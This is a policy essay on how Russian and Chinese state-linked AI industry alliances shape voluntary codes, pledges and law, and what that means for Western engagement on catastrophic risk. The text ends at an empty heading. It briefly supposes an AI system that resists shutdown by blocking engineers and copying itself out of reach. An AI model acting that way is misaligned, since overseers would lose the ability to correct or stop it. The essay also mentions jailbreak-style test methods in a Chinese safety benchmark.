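# Engaging state-aligned AI industries in Russia and China on catastrophic risk

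## Who would be engaged, and about what

AI companies in China and Russia belong to industry alliances that the state sponsors or leads, and these alliances write many of the voluntary rules on how their members should build and use AI. A Western scientist or official who wants to discuss the risk of an AI disaster with a Chinese or Russian company will therefore often meet a body that also answers to the state. In Moscow it may be the AI Alliance, which the state-owned bank Sber, the internet company Yandex and four others founded in 2019. In Beijing it may be the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), which operates out of a research academy under the industry ministry. The alliances' representatives may be excellent engineers who worry about the technology themselves, but they may still need permission to say so.

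The first reason to talk to them anyway is China's position in AI. ABC News, in *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), quoted an essay by Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, who wants developers to slow down. He wrote that a worldwide slowdown would require cooperation with China, "the autocratic country with by far the most advanced AI ...". He also asked Washington to keep restricting China's purchases of advanced chips. The Chinese foreign ministry responded by warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The same week, Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to the United States, told a security conference in Beijing that the two countries should expand their dialogue on AI. People on both sides want to talk about the danger, but each side suspects the other of using it to gain an advantage.

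### The harm in question

Catastrophic risk is the chance that advanced AI causes harm on a very large scale. The simplest way this could happen is misuse. For example, a small group could use an AI model to find a flaw in the software that runs power stations and write an attack, then launch it in twenty countries on one night. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, has a similar worry. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) summarises a September 2026 article in which he named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT as models that make it easier to find software vulnerabilities and turn them into weapons. He also listed threats to China's political and ideological security, which few Western visitors would count as catastrophic risks.

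People could lose control of an AI system without anyone intending harm. For example, a system told to run a company's data centres without interruption might treat a shutdown as an interruption, block the engineers who attempt one, and copy itself to machines they cannot reach. Researchers call a system "misaligned" when its goals differ from those its makers intended. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for people who organise meetings between American and Chinese experts, puts this danger at the centre of the agenda. It also suggests not discussing military uses of AI, because people tend to see national security as a contest that one side must lose, whereas an accident might hurt everyone.

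This advice leaves out escalation between states. On 6 July 2026, at Zaporizhzhia in Ukraine, a drone that had lost contact with its operator chose its own targets and killed three civilians, according to Dubow's opinion article *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (2026). Three deaths are a crime or a tragedy, but they fall far short of a catastrophe in the sense used here. However, if a similar weapon struck on the border between two nuclear powers during a crisis, and neither command could tell the other with any confidence whether a human had given the order, a war could begin.

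### Associations with a licence

The arrangement that the Western visitor runs into is what political scientists call corporatism. Schmitter (1974), in *Still the Century of Corporatism?*, drew on his studies of Brazil and Portugal to define it as a way of linking organised interests to the state through a few associations. Each association is the only one in its field, has compulsory membership, does not compete with the others, and is "recognized or licensed (if not created) by the state". The state gives each association a monopoly on speaking for its field, and in exchange the association accepts controls on whom it chooses as leaders and what it demands.

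Suppose, by contrast, that a dozen software companies form an independent trade association to lobby on data protection. They write a charter, pay dues and elect a chair, and any of them can leave and found a rival. A minister who dislikes their position can refuse to meet them but cannot replace the chair. Schmitter calls a system of such groups pluralism, and part of his definition is that the state does not license, subsidise or create the groups, or control their leaders or demands.

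The same list shows how a state can control an association. Licensing is the bluntest method, since an association that needs permission to exist will avoid positions that put the permission at risk. Control of the leadership is subtler, because a chair who owes the job to a ministry, or comes from a state company, does not need instructions. Money has a similar effect, whether through subsidies or government contracts for member companies. Access is harder to recognise as control because members experience it as a benefit. An alliance with a permanent seat on the committee that drafts AI rules can shape those rules, but it can lose the seat by objecting too loudly. Schmitter found "permanent institutionalization of access" among the features that helped such systems last, alongside the co-optation of leaders and occasional physical repression.

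Closeness to government alone does not show which kind of country one is in. Schmitter classed Sweden, Switzerland and the Netherlands as corporatist, along with Portugal. Their associations had the same outward form as Portugal's but had largely won their monopolies for themselves, which he called societal corporatism. In state corporatism, the state grants the monopolies and the associations depend on the state. *Theories and practices of neocorporatism* (2005) describes state-corporatist associations under twentieth-century dictatorships as "transmission belts of a governing party".

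The corporatist label fits China less neatly than its users sometimes suppose. Schmitter put the Soviet system in a separate category, "monist", in which a single party creates, subsidises and licenses the associations, and he declined even to speculate about corporatism in socialist economies. Today's China has one ruling party and a large private AI industry, so it has features of both models. Schmitter also presented corporatism as an ideal type that no real country need match in full, but its parts can be checked separately. The concept is probably most useful here for asking who licensed each alliance, who picked its chair, who pays for it and what access it can provide.

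That last question matters because the holds have benefits as well as drawbacks. An alliance that has to clear its statements with a ministry says less, and later, but it already has officials' attention when it does speak. An independent association could endorse a safety proposal quickly and find that no minister reads it.

### Who speaks for whom

Diplomats sort meetings by who attends. In Track 1, officials talk to officials, and their agreements can commit their governments. The meeting that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping planned for September 2026 in Washington was Track 1. Track 2 brings together only private experts, such as professors, company researchers or retired generals, who can discuss almost anything but make almost no commitments. Track 1.5 mixes officials with private experts, so that an official can hear an idea without having to accept or reject it on the government's behalf.

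State corporatism blurs these distinctions. Track 2 participants can have ties to government, but Guest and colleagues explain that there must be a shared understanding that they speak in a personal capacity. They expect Chinese participants to have closer government connections than American ones, on average. Their example is the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which was one of China's leading developers of advanced models when they wrote in 2023 and received funding from both the central government and the city of Beijing. They could think of no clear American equivalent. On paper, a researcher from such an institution is a private expert. An official of the AIIA is even harder to classify.

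The same imbalance existed at the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from the rival Cold War blocs met as individuals but Soviet participants had closer ties to their government than American ones did. Guest and colleagues do not see this as a reason to exclude Chinese experts, but they expect these ties to limit what some can say and to affect how others interpret it. They advise organisers to make sure everyone understands how little influence each participant may have at home. Otherwise, when a participant's institution does the opposite of what he or she said, the others will conclude that they were lied to.

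### How far behind, and why it matters

China and Russia differ most obviously in what their companies can build. Many Chinese developers release their models with open weights, meaning that anyone can download and run them without the developer's help. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI capability, compared the best open-weight models with the best closed ones, which users can reach only through the company that owns them. It found that the open models had trailed by four months on average since January 2026. On Epoch's combined index, Kimi K2.6, which the Beijing company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released three days later, scored 158.2. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed Kimi K2.6's score five months earlier.

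Other measures give longer delays. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. The gap is probably smaller on public tests because developers can train their models on the questions, deliberately or not. In Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of its findings, open models were about seven months behind on a furniture assembly test.

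The gap also changes over time. In May 2026 Amodei estimated that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Moonshot released Kimi K3, a new rival to the American models. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world in July, but by mid-September newer American models had pushed it down to ninth, ABC News reported. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3 percent in October, the smallest on record. The newspaper is state-run, and a small difference in scores can still take months to close. In late November Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months as export controls took greater effect.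 A fair estimate from these sources is four to ten months, perhaps towards the longer end for dangerous skills such as hacking.

Chinese developers affect the risk of misuse even with a lag of that size. If an American company discovers that its newest model can help an amateur break into a power grid, it can restrict access. But once a Chinese company publishes the weights of a similarly capable model, perhaps half a year later, nobody can recall the copies. Decisions about what to release are therefore among the most useful things a Western scientist could discuss with Chinese developers.

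Russia's companies are further behind. Anton Frolov, who runs generative AI at Sber, said in an interview that its models were about six months behind Chinese models and about twelve behind the best American ones (Фещук, *В Сбербанке сообщили о темпах и основных векторах развития ИИ-моделей в России*, Vesti, 2026). He called the delay "not fatal" and blamed poor access to advanced chips. Because he was describing his own bank's products, his figures are more likely to understate the delay than to overstate it. Sber's chief executive, German Gref, told a company conference that he feared the lag would persist (*Герман Греф заявил об отставании российских нейросетей от китайских моделей ИИ*, Говорит Москва). Participants at a security conference in September expected the gap to widen because of a lack of computing power (*Директор по развитию ИИ в «Яндексе»*, BFM.ru, 2026).

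In October, Ukrainian drones struck data centres belonging to Sber and Yandex. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) describes the strikes as adding to existing shortages of chips and electricity. Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, calls Sber's GigaChat a niche product for the domestic market, mainly the state sector. He attributes Russia's weakness in AI to the war, sanctions, the emigration of specialists and, more fundamentally, courts and property rights that do not protect successful businesses from the powerful. On his account, more chips would help but would not fix the underlying problem.

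Russia seems unlikely to build the most dangerous model, but it is worth engaging because it has nuclear weapons, uses AI in a war, and wants other countries to adopt its approach to governing AI. Kontur's *Russia’s AI industry fuels the war*, a Ukrainian study of 106 Russian AI companies, describes software that lets drones navigate without satellite signals and recognise people and vehicles. A new Russian law puts domestic models under state control, and Moscow hopes to sell the same arrangement abroad, according to the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* (2026).

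So the two countries call for separate judgements. With China, the natural subjects are how to test powerful models, when to withhold their weights and what to do if a system escapes control, and the companies and laboratories know a good deal about all of them. With Russia, the pressing subject is escalation, where generals and the Kremlin make the decisions, and a conversation with Sber's engineers can address only a small part of it. The risks differ too. Kontur found that most of the companies in its study were not under sanctions, so a Western university that checks a prospective Russian partner against a sanctions list may still help a firm that works for the war. That is a strong reason for caution about Russian companies, but it has no bearing on whether to engage a Chinese laboratory that studies how models fail.

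The word "authoritarian" describes a political system in which a few people hold power and the rest have no regular means of removing them, not the opinions of everyone who lives under it. A machine-learning researcher in Shanghai or a physicist in Novosibirsk may fear losing control of AI as much as any colleague in London does. The system does affect what outsiders can learn about those opinions. A Chinese scientist who says nothing about a danger may be deeply worried by it, and one who repeats the official line may not believe it.

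## How Russia's AI Alliance writes and spreads its code

It is hard to find out what individual Russian engineers believe about the dangers of AI, but their employers have written down a common position. The AI Alliance drafted an AI Ethics Code in 2021, and well over a thousand organisations have since signed it. The Code is a good example of Russian companies and the Russian state settling a rule together. The companies that wrote it went on to supervise it, promote it abroad and help draft the AI law that Vladimir Putin signed in July 2026.

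### Six founders

Putin approved a national AI strategy by decree on 10 October 2019. On 9 November he spoke as six organisations signed the agreement that created the alliance, East-West Digital News reported. The state controlled three of them: Sberbank (now Sber), the country's largest bank; RDIF, the sovereign investment fund; and Gazprom Neft, the oil arm of the state gas company Gazprom. The private conglomerate Sistema controls the fourth, the mobile operator MTS. The other two, Yandex and Mail.ru, were private internet companies with foreign shareholders. State-linked companies took control of Mail.ru, by then renamed VK, at the end of 2021, and a group of Russian investors bought Yandex's Russian business in 2024.

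At first the alliance was not a legal entity, and any company could join. Its founders planned to take part in writing new regulations but not to ask for money from the state budget. A deputy prime minister, Maxim Akimov, coordinated the work on the government's side. By 2023 the alliance was a formal association whose members included the petrochemical company SIBUR and the steelmaker Severstal, according to the AI Alliance's *AI Journey* (2023).

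Schmitter's definition of state corporatism only partly fits the AI Alliance. Nobody had to join, and the founders planned to fund it themselves. But state-controlled organisations held half the founding seats, and the chairman of the supervisory board, Alexander Vedyakhin, is the second-ranking executive of Sberbank.

### What the signatories promise

The alliance wrote the Code with support from the Presidential Administration, the economics ministry and the Analytical Center, the government's in-house think tank. It also discussed the text at the upper house of parliament, the Civic Chamber (a consultative body) and Digital Economy, an industry organisation. The alliance adopted the Code on 26 October 2021 at a forum attended by Sergey Kiriyenko, first deputy head of the Presidential Administration, and Dmitry Chernyshenko, a deputy prime minister. Vedyakhin told the audience that Sberbank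 had contributed considerably to the text.

According to the AI Alliance's *AI Ethics Code* page, the code is non-binding, joining it is voluntary, and it "applies only to civil developments". It therefore excludes military AI and, with it, escalation between states, which is the subject most worth raising with Russia.

The code's firmest provisions for civilian AI concern human control. People always bear responsibility for what an AI system does, according to the summary in DataGuidance's *Russia* (2024). Developers and users should keep systems under comprehensive human supervision and should not leave moral choices to them. AI systems have no legal status or moral autonomy, so they cannot bear responsibility themselves.

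Under the Code's main provision on severe harm, anyone making a decision about AI that could significantly affect society should first obtain a scientifically verified forecast of the social and economic risks, with experts from several disciplines. Developers should also assess risks at every stage of a system's life and watch for harmful effects over the short, medium and long term. If Sberbank wanted to let an AI agent approve payments for half the country, for example, it should first commission a study of what could go wrong, including a failure that froze everyone's accounts at once, and keep monitoring after the launch. But no outsider has to check the study, and the bank may launch the agent however alarming the findings are.

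One short clause, on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system could build better versions of itself, comes closer to what Western safety researchers worry about. Under it, developers should cooperate in tracking how anyone might create a general or "strong" AI and in preventing the threats it could bring, and the state should control its use. So the drafters had thought about loss of control a year before ChatGPT appeared.

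The Code doesn't list dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a pathogen, or set a threshold at which a developer should withhold a model. In *Political Philosophy of Technology and Responsible Innovation in a Multipolar World*, Mikhailovsky and Seredkina (2025), two Russian philosophers who defend the Code, call its ethical provisions "largely declarative in form" and in need of further work. That description fits the forecasting clause, which asks for the right thing but leaves out nearly everything a company would need to know to do it. The job of filling the gaps went to a commission.

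### The commission

The signatories elected the Commission on AI Ethics on 30 May 2022. According to the AI Alliance's *A Commission on AI Ethics has been established in Russia* (2022), its ten members included employees of Yandex and MTS, academics from five universities, and representatives of the Skolkovo technology foundation and a policy research centre. Its chairman, Andrey Neznamov, ran Sberbank's centre for AI regulation. The alliance became the commission's secretariat. Neznamov said Russia had already developed both the Code and "the tools to monitor compliance".

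The commission grew after a new vote in 2024, and 23 members are now listed on the Code's page. The newcomers include a vice-president of the national bar, a manager from the mobile operator Beeline, an official of the Analytical Center and the alliance's own first deputy director general. Neznamov still chairs the commission. Sberbank and Yandex are just as prominent in the alliance's long White Paper on the subject, edited by Neznamov, Krainov and colleagues (2025). Three of its four editors worked for Sberbank, and the fourth, Alexander Krainov, directs AI development at Yandex.

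The commission set up one working group to write a method for assessing risks, another to collect good practice and a third to define how it would judge whether signatories comply. Its public output has been on other subjects. The alliance's chronology lists recommendations on the moral dilemmas of self-driving cars, the transparency of algorithms and "digital simulations", followed by a separate code for medicine. These are reasonable subjects for an ethics body, but none concerns the danger that an AI system escapes control or helps someone attack a power grid. More recently the alliance added an advisory council that includes clergy and engineers. The AI Alliance's *AI Ethics Advisory Council* names an archpriest who teaches at the St Petersburg Theological Academy, a mufti and Krainov as members.

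Nothing in the public record shows that the commission has ever sanctioned anyone. It can decide on applications to join, set up working groups, ask signatories for information, and recommend rules to the government, but none of these is a penalty. The chronology lists dozens of signing ceremonies and two award ceremonies for ethical AI, but no reprimand, suspension or expulsion. The commission may have pressed a company privately, which the chronology would not show. A public case would be hard to miss. It would also be awkward if it involved GigaChat, Sberbank's chatbot, because the chairman works for Sberbank and would have to judge the complaint.

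Members of the public can use a form to send the commission questions and examples of unethical use, and it publishes some of its answers. One answer narrows a principle that the alliance listed when it announced the Code in 2021, that AI should identify itself when it communicates with people. Asked whether people should always know that they are dealing with AI, the commission answered that disclosure is desirable but that the requirement "should not be applied universally", because disclosure may be unjustified in some situations and the fact is already obvious in others. This answer is defensible, but it leaves each company free to decide when the principle applies.

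Ethics officers are probably the most promising mechanism for safety work. Every signatory is supposed to appoint one, and the Global Digital Forum's *From Principles to Practice* calls them a distinctive feature of the Russian model. An officer at Yandex or Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, would give foreign scientists a named contact whose job includes AI risk. How much an officer can do depends on the employer, and there is no public evidence that one has stopped or delayed a product.

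### Who has signed

The number of signatories has grown fast, mostly through ceremonies at conferences. To sign up, an organisation emails the alliance an electronically signed form, which the commission reviews.

| When | Signatories | Foreign signatories | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | about 30 | not given | AI Alliance |
| May 2022 | more than four dozen | not given | AI Alliance |
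| November 2023 | more than 330 | 27, from 20 countries | AI Alliance |
| September 2024 | 820 | not given | DataGuidance |
| 2025 | more than 900 | more than 50 companies | Global Digital Forum |
| Latest count | 1,294 | not given | AI Alliance |

More than half of the 2024 total came from a technology congress in September, where 423 organisations signed together. The number of foreign signatories has grown, but their share fell from about 8 percent in late 2023 to about 6 percent in 2025. These figures show how many organisations the alliance and its friends in government can gather to sign, but little about how signatories behave, since signing requires almost nothing of an organisation and the commission has published no results of compliance checks.

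According to the Code's page, organizations that sign it get a place in Russia's largest self-regulation body "on equal terms" with leading companies and government agencies. That access may matter more to a regional university or a small software company than the Code's ethical commitments.

### Taking the Code abroad

Promoting Russian rules in other countries is official policy. Neznamov, Chache and Churilova, who all worked for Sberbank, explain in *What is “Regulatory Path” for Russia?* (2025) that Putin's 2024 revision of the national strategy includes the aim of promoting Russian technologies and ethical standards abroad. The government also wants a large influence on international and regional AI regulation by 2030.

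The alliance first took the Code to neighbours and friendly governments. It presented the Code to an AI council in Uzbekistan in 2022, and organisations in Belarus signed it in several rounds. Fifteen foreign companies joined at the Russia–Africa forum in 2023, and the alliance's chronology also lists a memorandum on AI ethics with Iran, signed in Tehran. An International Expert Council now has 40 members in 23 countries, about half of them in Africa. Many run small consultancies or technology companies. None of the members comes from the United States or from China, India, Brazil or South Africa, Russia's original BRICS partners.

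The Russian alliance reaches the BRICS countries through a separate organisation, the AI Alliance Network, which it helped to launch in 2024. The network links national AI associations instead of asking foreign companies to sign a Russian text. In Khaleej Times' *Russia contributes to building the global AI architecture* (2025), Vedyakhin said it had 17 associations from 14 countries, with more than 7,000 partners between them. Members came from the enlarged BRICS group and from Azerbaijan, Belarus, Chile, Cuba and Serbia, among others, and the Russian alliance chaired the secretariat in 2025. Vedyakhin was also negotiating with associations and universities in eight Arab countries.

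Vedyakhin was candid about the commercial side. He wants BRICS members to harmonise their AI rules because that would ease the exchange of technology, and he mentioned that GigaChat can answer in Arabic. Russian suppliers would already meet rules that another government modelled on Russia's. For now, harmonisation is mostly an ambition. Joining the network does not oblige an association to adopt the Code, and China, the only BRICS member with advanced models of its own, has its own rules and no obvious reason to adopt Russia's.

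The network's scientific programme is more relevant to catastrophic risk than the Code is. In 2025 it held nine workshops in eight countries, including China, and more than 200 scientists from 25 countries took part in the wider project. They discussed when artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive, how AI agents will develop, and technologies for AI safety. A Western researcher studying Russian and Pakistani specialists' views on the timing of AGI could learn more from these scientists than from the Code's 1,294 signatures.

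### A gift to industry?

The most developed criticism of the Code is in *The limitation of ethics-based approaches to regulating artificial intelligence* (Papyshev and Yarime, 2022), which draws on interviews with 50 Russian policymakers, company representatives and academics. Papyshev and Yarime concluded that the big technology companies had strongly influenced the rules from the beginning. The companies saw a chance to escape oversight and "washed out" concrete regulatory measures from the policy, leaving unenforceable principles. They also concluded that the government deliberately allowed this, because it wanted to protect the domestic technology sector from the effects of sanctions by removing legal obstacles, and believed that putting local innovation ahead of consumer protection would benefit the public.

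Papyshev and Yarime call the result a regulatory gift, which a government gives knowingly and in good faith. In regulatory capture, by contrast, an industry gains control of its regulator and turns it against the public interest. Papyshev and Yarime argue that the harm from a regulatory gift comes later and may be unintended, because companies can point to an ethics code as proof of responsibility while changing nothing, a practice critics call ethics washing.

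Sberbank's Neznamov, Chache and Churilova cite Russian surveys that fit this argument. The share of AI developers who saw regulation as a major obstacle fell from 35 percent in 2021 to 22 percent in 2023, the first years of the Code. The three writers present this decline, which benefits developers, as good news.

Mikhailovsky and Seredkina read the same history differently. They wrote partly in response to Gu Chao's research group at Peking University, which rated Russia high on central control but low on collaboration between the state, companies and scholars, and rated China high on both. They reply that the Code came out of "genuinely transdisciplinary dialogue" among the Bank of Russia and other government agencies, the Institute of Philosophy of the Russian Academy of Sciences, the Higher School of Economics (a state university in Moscow), Sberbank, Yandex and specialists in law and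 information security. Mikhailovsky and Seredkina think the ethics officers turned that dialogue into a lasting institution.

Their list of participants is good evidence that many kinds of people were involved, but weaker evidence about whose views prevailed. A philosopher can spend months on a drafting committee and get only a paragraph on cultural diversity, while the companies avoid a liability rule. The case would be much stronger with an example of a clause that scholars or officials had pushed through against the companies' wishes, but Mikhailovsky and Seredkina do not give one. They also concede that Russian society takes almost no part in decisions about technology, which the system leaves to experts and administrators.

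The gift theory has limits, because Russia does have binding rules on AI in some areas where it can kill people. A law of July 2024 requires companies that test driverless vehicles and other new technology under special legal regimes to insure themselves against harm to life, health and property, and a commission must investigate when harm occurs. Putin had asked for clearer rules on liability several times. This suggests that the government prefers light rules where the harm is diffuse and accepts heavier ones where a specific person could be injured or killed. A disaster caused by a general-purpose model has no such obvious victim in advance.

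The two accounts also overlap more than either acknowledges. Officials, scholars and companies can sincerely work together on a text that places no enforceable duty on the companies, and most of them would have seen it as consensus.

### From the Code to the law

For a few months in 2026, Russia seemed about to replace this voluntary system with binding duties. The plan for regulating AI up to 2024 had expired, and the alliance had drafted a successor that runs to 2030. A first draft law had gone out for public discussion in February 2025. Then, on 26 February 2026, Putin created a presidential commission on AI development (Business Magazine, *Putin Signs Decree Establishing Commission on AI Technology Development*, 2026), and the government published a much tougher draft.

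That draft covered the whole AI market. Digital Watch's *Russia advances draft AI regulation framework* (2026) reports that operators would have had to test their systems for uses that could break Russian law. Federal security bodies would have checked a special class of "trusted" models. The tests would have covered any illegal use, which in Russia includes a good deal of political speech, so a Western safety researcher would not have welcomed all of them. But the draft would have created Russia's first general legal duty to examine AI systems for harmful uses.

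Businesses objected strongly to the draft, and the government softened it in May, according to National Capital's *Government Policy in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A presidential council of civil-law experts also found that parts of it contradicted the Civil Code. By the time the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, adopted the bill on 8 July, the drafters had removed its provisions on trusted models and liability and its ban on cross-border AI services, according to the law firm Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The bill's title had also changed, from the principles of state regulation to support for the development of AI.

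Putin signed the result as Federal Law No. 243-FZ, published on 26 July 2026. It applies to large general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. That threshold is low enough to include almost every modern chatbot, so it doesn't single out the most capable. The law creates two privileged categories. A Russian company must develop a "sovereign" model entirely by itself, while a "national" model may include foreign open-source components. *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) reported that most Russian models build on Alibaba's Qwen, which makes the second category convenient.

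Developers in both categories can receive state support and may train on publicly available copyrighted works without asking the owners. In exchange, they must process data in Russian-owned data centres, and their models must conform to Russian law and "traditional spiritual and moral values". The government can require certain sectors to use only these models, with a transition period until September 2032 for systems already in place.

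The statute keeps very little of the Code's forecasting clause. Developers of sovereign and national models must take measures to keep them secure, write rules for updating and retiring them, and keep technical documentation. The law does not specify the security measures, and Denuo's list of duties does not include forecasting social risks or testing. The statute also keeps very little of the disclosure principle. Companies must give users a way to label AI-generated images, audio and video, but users may decline. Violators are liable in principle, but the authorities have not yet set any penalties, according to the Association of European Businesses' *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026).

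In a July interview at a Shanghai conference, which the AI Alliance (2026) summarised, Vedyakhin credited the alliance with presenting a "consolidated business position" on the bill. He said that heads of its member companies sit on the presidential AI body and lead that body's main working groups. He did not specify which provisions the alliance had asked the government to drop, so its responsibility for any particular cut is an inference. The direction of the changes is clear enough, though, and it matches what Papyshev and Yarime described four years earlier, this time in a statute.

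Natalya Kasperskaya, who heads the security software company InfoWatch, attacked the bill for "fundamentally ignoring security issues" and for cementing the dominance of Sberbank and Yandex. She lobbies for a rival part of the industry and would probably have gained from compulsory security checks, but her complaint about security is easy to confirm from the bill's text.

Companies did not get everything they might have wanted. The requirement on values, the data-centre rules and the power to close whole sectors to foreign models all give the state more control, and the alliance's members accepted them. Large Russian firms can tolerate these conditions, and some profit from them because they keep competitors out.

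The government still has to write most of the law's detail. The main provisions took effect on 1 September 2026, and the developers' duties follow on 1 March 2027. Before then officials must decide how to verify a model's values, and they could also spell out what "security" requires. A test for whether a model helps people attack power grids would fit under the security requirement without any change to the law. A foreign scientist with a good method for such a test could submit it, and the recipient would quite possibly work for Sberbank.

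## How China's industry alliance turns policy into company promises

A research academy under China's industry ministry drafts the country's counterparts to Russia's AI Ethics Code, and companies sign them. The academy also tests models, leads work on technical standards and asks signatories what they have done, so the Chinese promises have had more follow-up than the Russian Code. But none of these promises commits a company to hold back a dangerous model.

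### From the ministry to the companies

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is the research arm of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. In October 2017 it led the group of institutions that launched China's AI industry alliance, the AIIA, according to New America's *Translation* (2019), an English version of the alliance's first pledge with a short account of its origins. By 2019 the alliance had more than 250 regular members, more than 125 council members and 29 vice-chairs, including Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Tsinghua University.

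Yu Xiaohui is both president of CAICT and secretary-general of the AIIA, and CAICT acts as the alliance's secretariat. Judged by who founded it and who leads it, two of the points in Schmitter's concept, the AIIA looks state-controlled. It is looser than the associations in his definition, though, because companies can decline to sign its pledges.

CAICT's influence starts with the drafting. Its officials led the alliance's working groups on AI governance in 2019 and 2020, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025). Singer traces China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, which followed in 2021 and 2022, to those groups' recommendations. If he is right, a company that sends a good lawyer to a working group can influence a regulation a year or two before the regulator publishes it. Even a company that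 cares little about the pledge itself therefore has a reason to take part.

The tests are probably a stronger lever. CAICT built an AI Safety Benchmark through the alliance, with more than 30 other organisations. CAICT's research report on AI safety governance (2026) describes more than a million test items and over 20 attack methods, such as prompts that trick a model into ignoring its instructions. The items originally covered content, data security and ethics. A new version in 2025 added frontier risks as one of five parts. If Alibaba and Baidu both entered models, and a state bank checked the results before choosing a supplier, engineers at both companies would work on whatever CAICT chose to measure.

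CAICT repeats the exercise regularly. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) reported that CAICT had invited companies to register for the year's first batch of assessments. CAICT also leads the drafting of an industry standard on how companies should manage AI risks, and it runs a database of AI vulnerabilities that security firms and independent hackers can contribute to.

An AI agent is a program that uses a model to carry out tasks on a computer. When an agent called OpenClaw spread across China in early 2026, the alliance collected best practices from cloud providers and ran security tests, according to *AI Safety in China #26*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. Millions of people may run agents, but a few companies rent out the servers, so promises from those companies can affect a large share of users.

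### The pledge of 2019

On 31 May 2019, the alliance published a draft *Joint Pledge* on industry self-discipline and gave its members and the public a month to comment. Most of the draft's 18 articles contain principles also found in other countries' ethics codes, such as fairness, privacy and transparency.

Under Article 5, signatories should make sure that people can supervise an AI system and promptly take it over, to avoid the effects of losing control of it. For example, if a logistics company's scheduling software began sending every lorry to the wrong city, a manager should be able to switch to manual dispatch at once. The alliance wrote this two years before the Russian Code, when the most advanced chatbots still struggled to hold a conversation.

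Under the other articles, signatories should look for ways to insure against the harm AI causes, carry out ethical reviews and accept supervision by society. The alliance keeps the right to revise and interpret the pledge, which sets no deadline, reporting duty or penalty. Under Article 11, members should make principles such as controllability measurable and build the capacity to assess them. This article led to, or at least anticipated, CAICT's later benchmark, which set out to do roughly that.

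### Seventeen companies and six promises

On 24 December 2024, 17 companies endorsed the alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). The signatories listed in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI and ByteDance's cloud business (*Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*, 2024). China Mobile and the AI arm of China Telecom, both state-owned, also signed. Moonshot, which later built Kimi K3, did not sign.

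The Chinese text resembles one that the British and South Korean governments announced at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the sixteen that first signed the Seoul text. The organisers had approached other Chinese companies, and Singer does not think their absence necessarily showed a lack of interest. 01.AI and MiniMax joined in February 2025, around the time of the next summit in Paris. Singer found similar promises and some identical wording in the two texts, and concluded that the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one. He thinks Beijing often puts international ideas into Chinese political language to give them domestic roots.

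The table sets the Chinese clauses beside the matching paragraphs of AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

| Subject | AIIA, December 2024 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | I. Name a safety leader, form a specialist team, set "realistic" risk baselines and take suitable measures for open-source releases | Assess risks throughout a model's life; assign roles and enough resources |
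| Testing | II. Attack-test models before release or update; give priority to reasoning and to uses such as health care, finance and law | Attack-test for severe and novel threats, using inside and outside testers |
| Data | III. Detect poisoned training data; encrypt and restrict operational data | No matching paragraph |
| Infrastructure | IV. Run regular penetration tests and plan for emergencies | Protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders |
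| Openness | V. Disclose safety measures and a model's abilities, limits and risks | Publish a safety framework; give governments details too sensitive to publish; explain what part outsiders play |
| Research | VI. Study bias and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots; publish the findings | Study the risks to society; keep improving risk assessment |
| Danger thresholds | None | Define the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and check how close each model is |
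| Stopping | None | Do not develop or deploy a model whose risk cannot be kept below the threshold |

The main difference is in the last two rows. A threshold is a limit that a company sets before it knows the test results. For instance, a developer might decide not to release any model that can break into a bank's network without human help. It would then test every version for that ability and hold back any that exceeded the limit until the safeguards worked. Under the Seoul text, a company has to write such limits down and explain how it chose them. Under the Chinese text, the same developer would appoint a safety leader, test the model, tell users about its weaknesses and release it. The "risk baselines" in the first clause come closest to a threshold, but the company chooses them, and the clause does not require it to act if a model fails to meet them.

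Singer argues that thresholds were left out because the government wants AI to drive growth and, after its crackdown on technology companies earlier in the decade, does not want to appear to be restraining them again. This is plausible, though CAICT's officials may also have left thresholds out simply to get 17 signatures.

The Chinese text is stronger on data and infrastructure, and it has a clause on open-source releases, which the Seoul text lacks. That clause should matter a great deal because many signatories publish their models' weights. Stephen Casper, a researcher who discussed safeguards at a Washington seminar on the International AI Safety Report 2026, said that "risk management and risk governance" were among the main bottlenecks for open models (Xu (2026), in *Experts examine AI's potential risks*). But the clause calls only for "appropriate" measures, and nobody has defined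 the word. A developer could satisfy it by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, even though users of open weights can undo that training.

### What the companies reported

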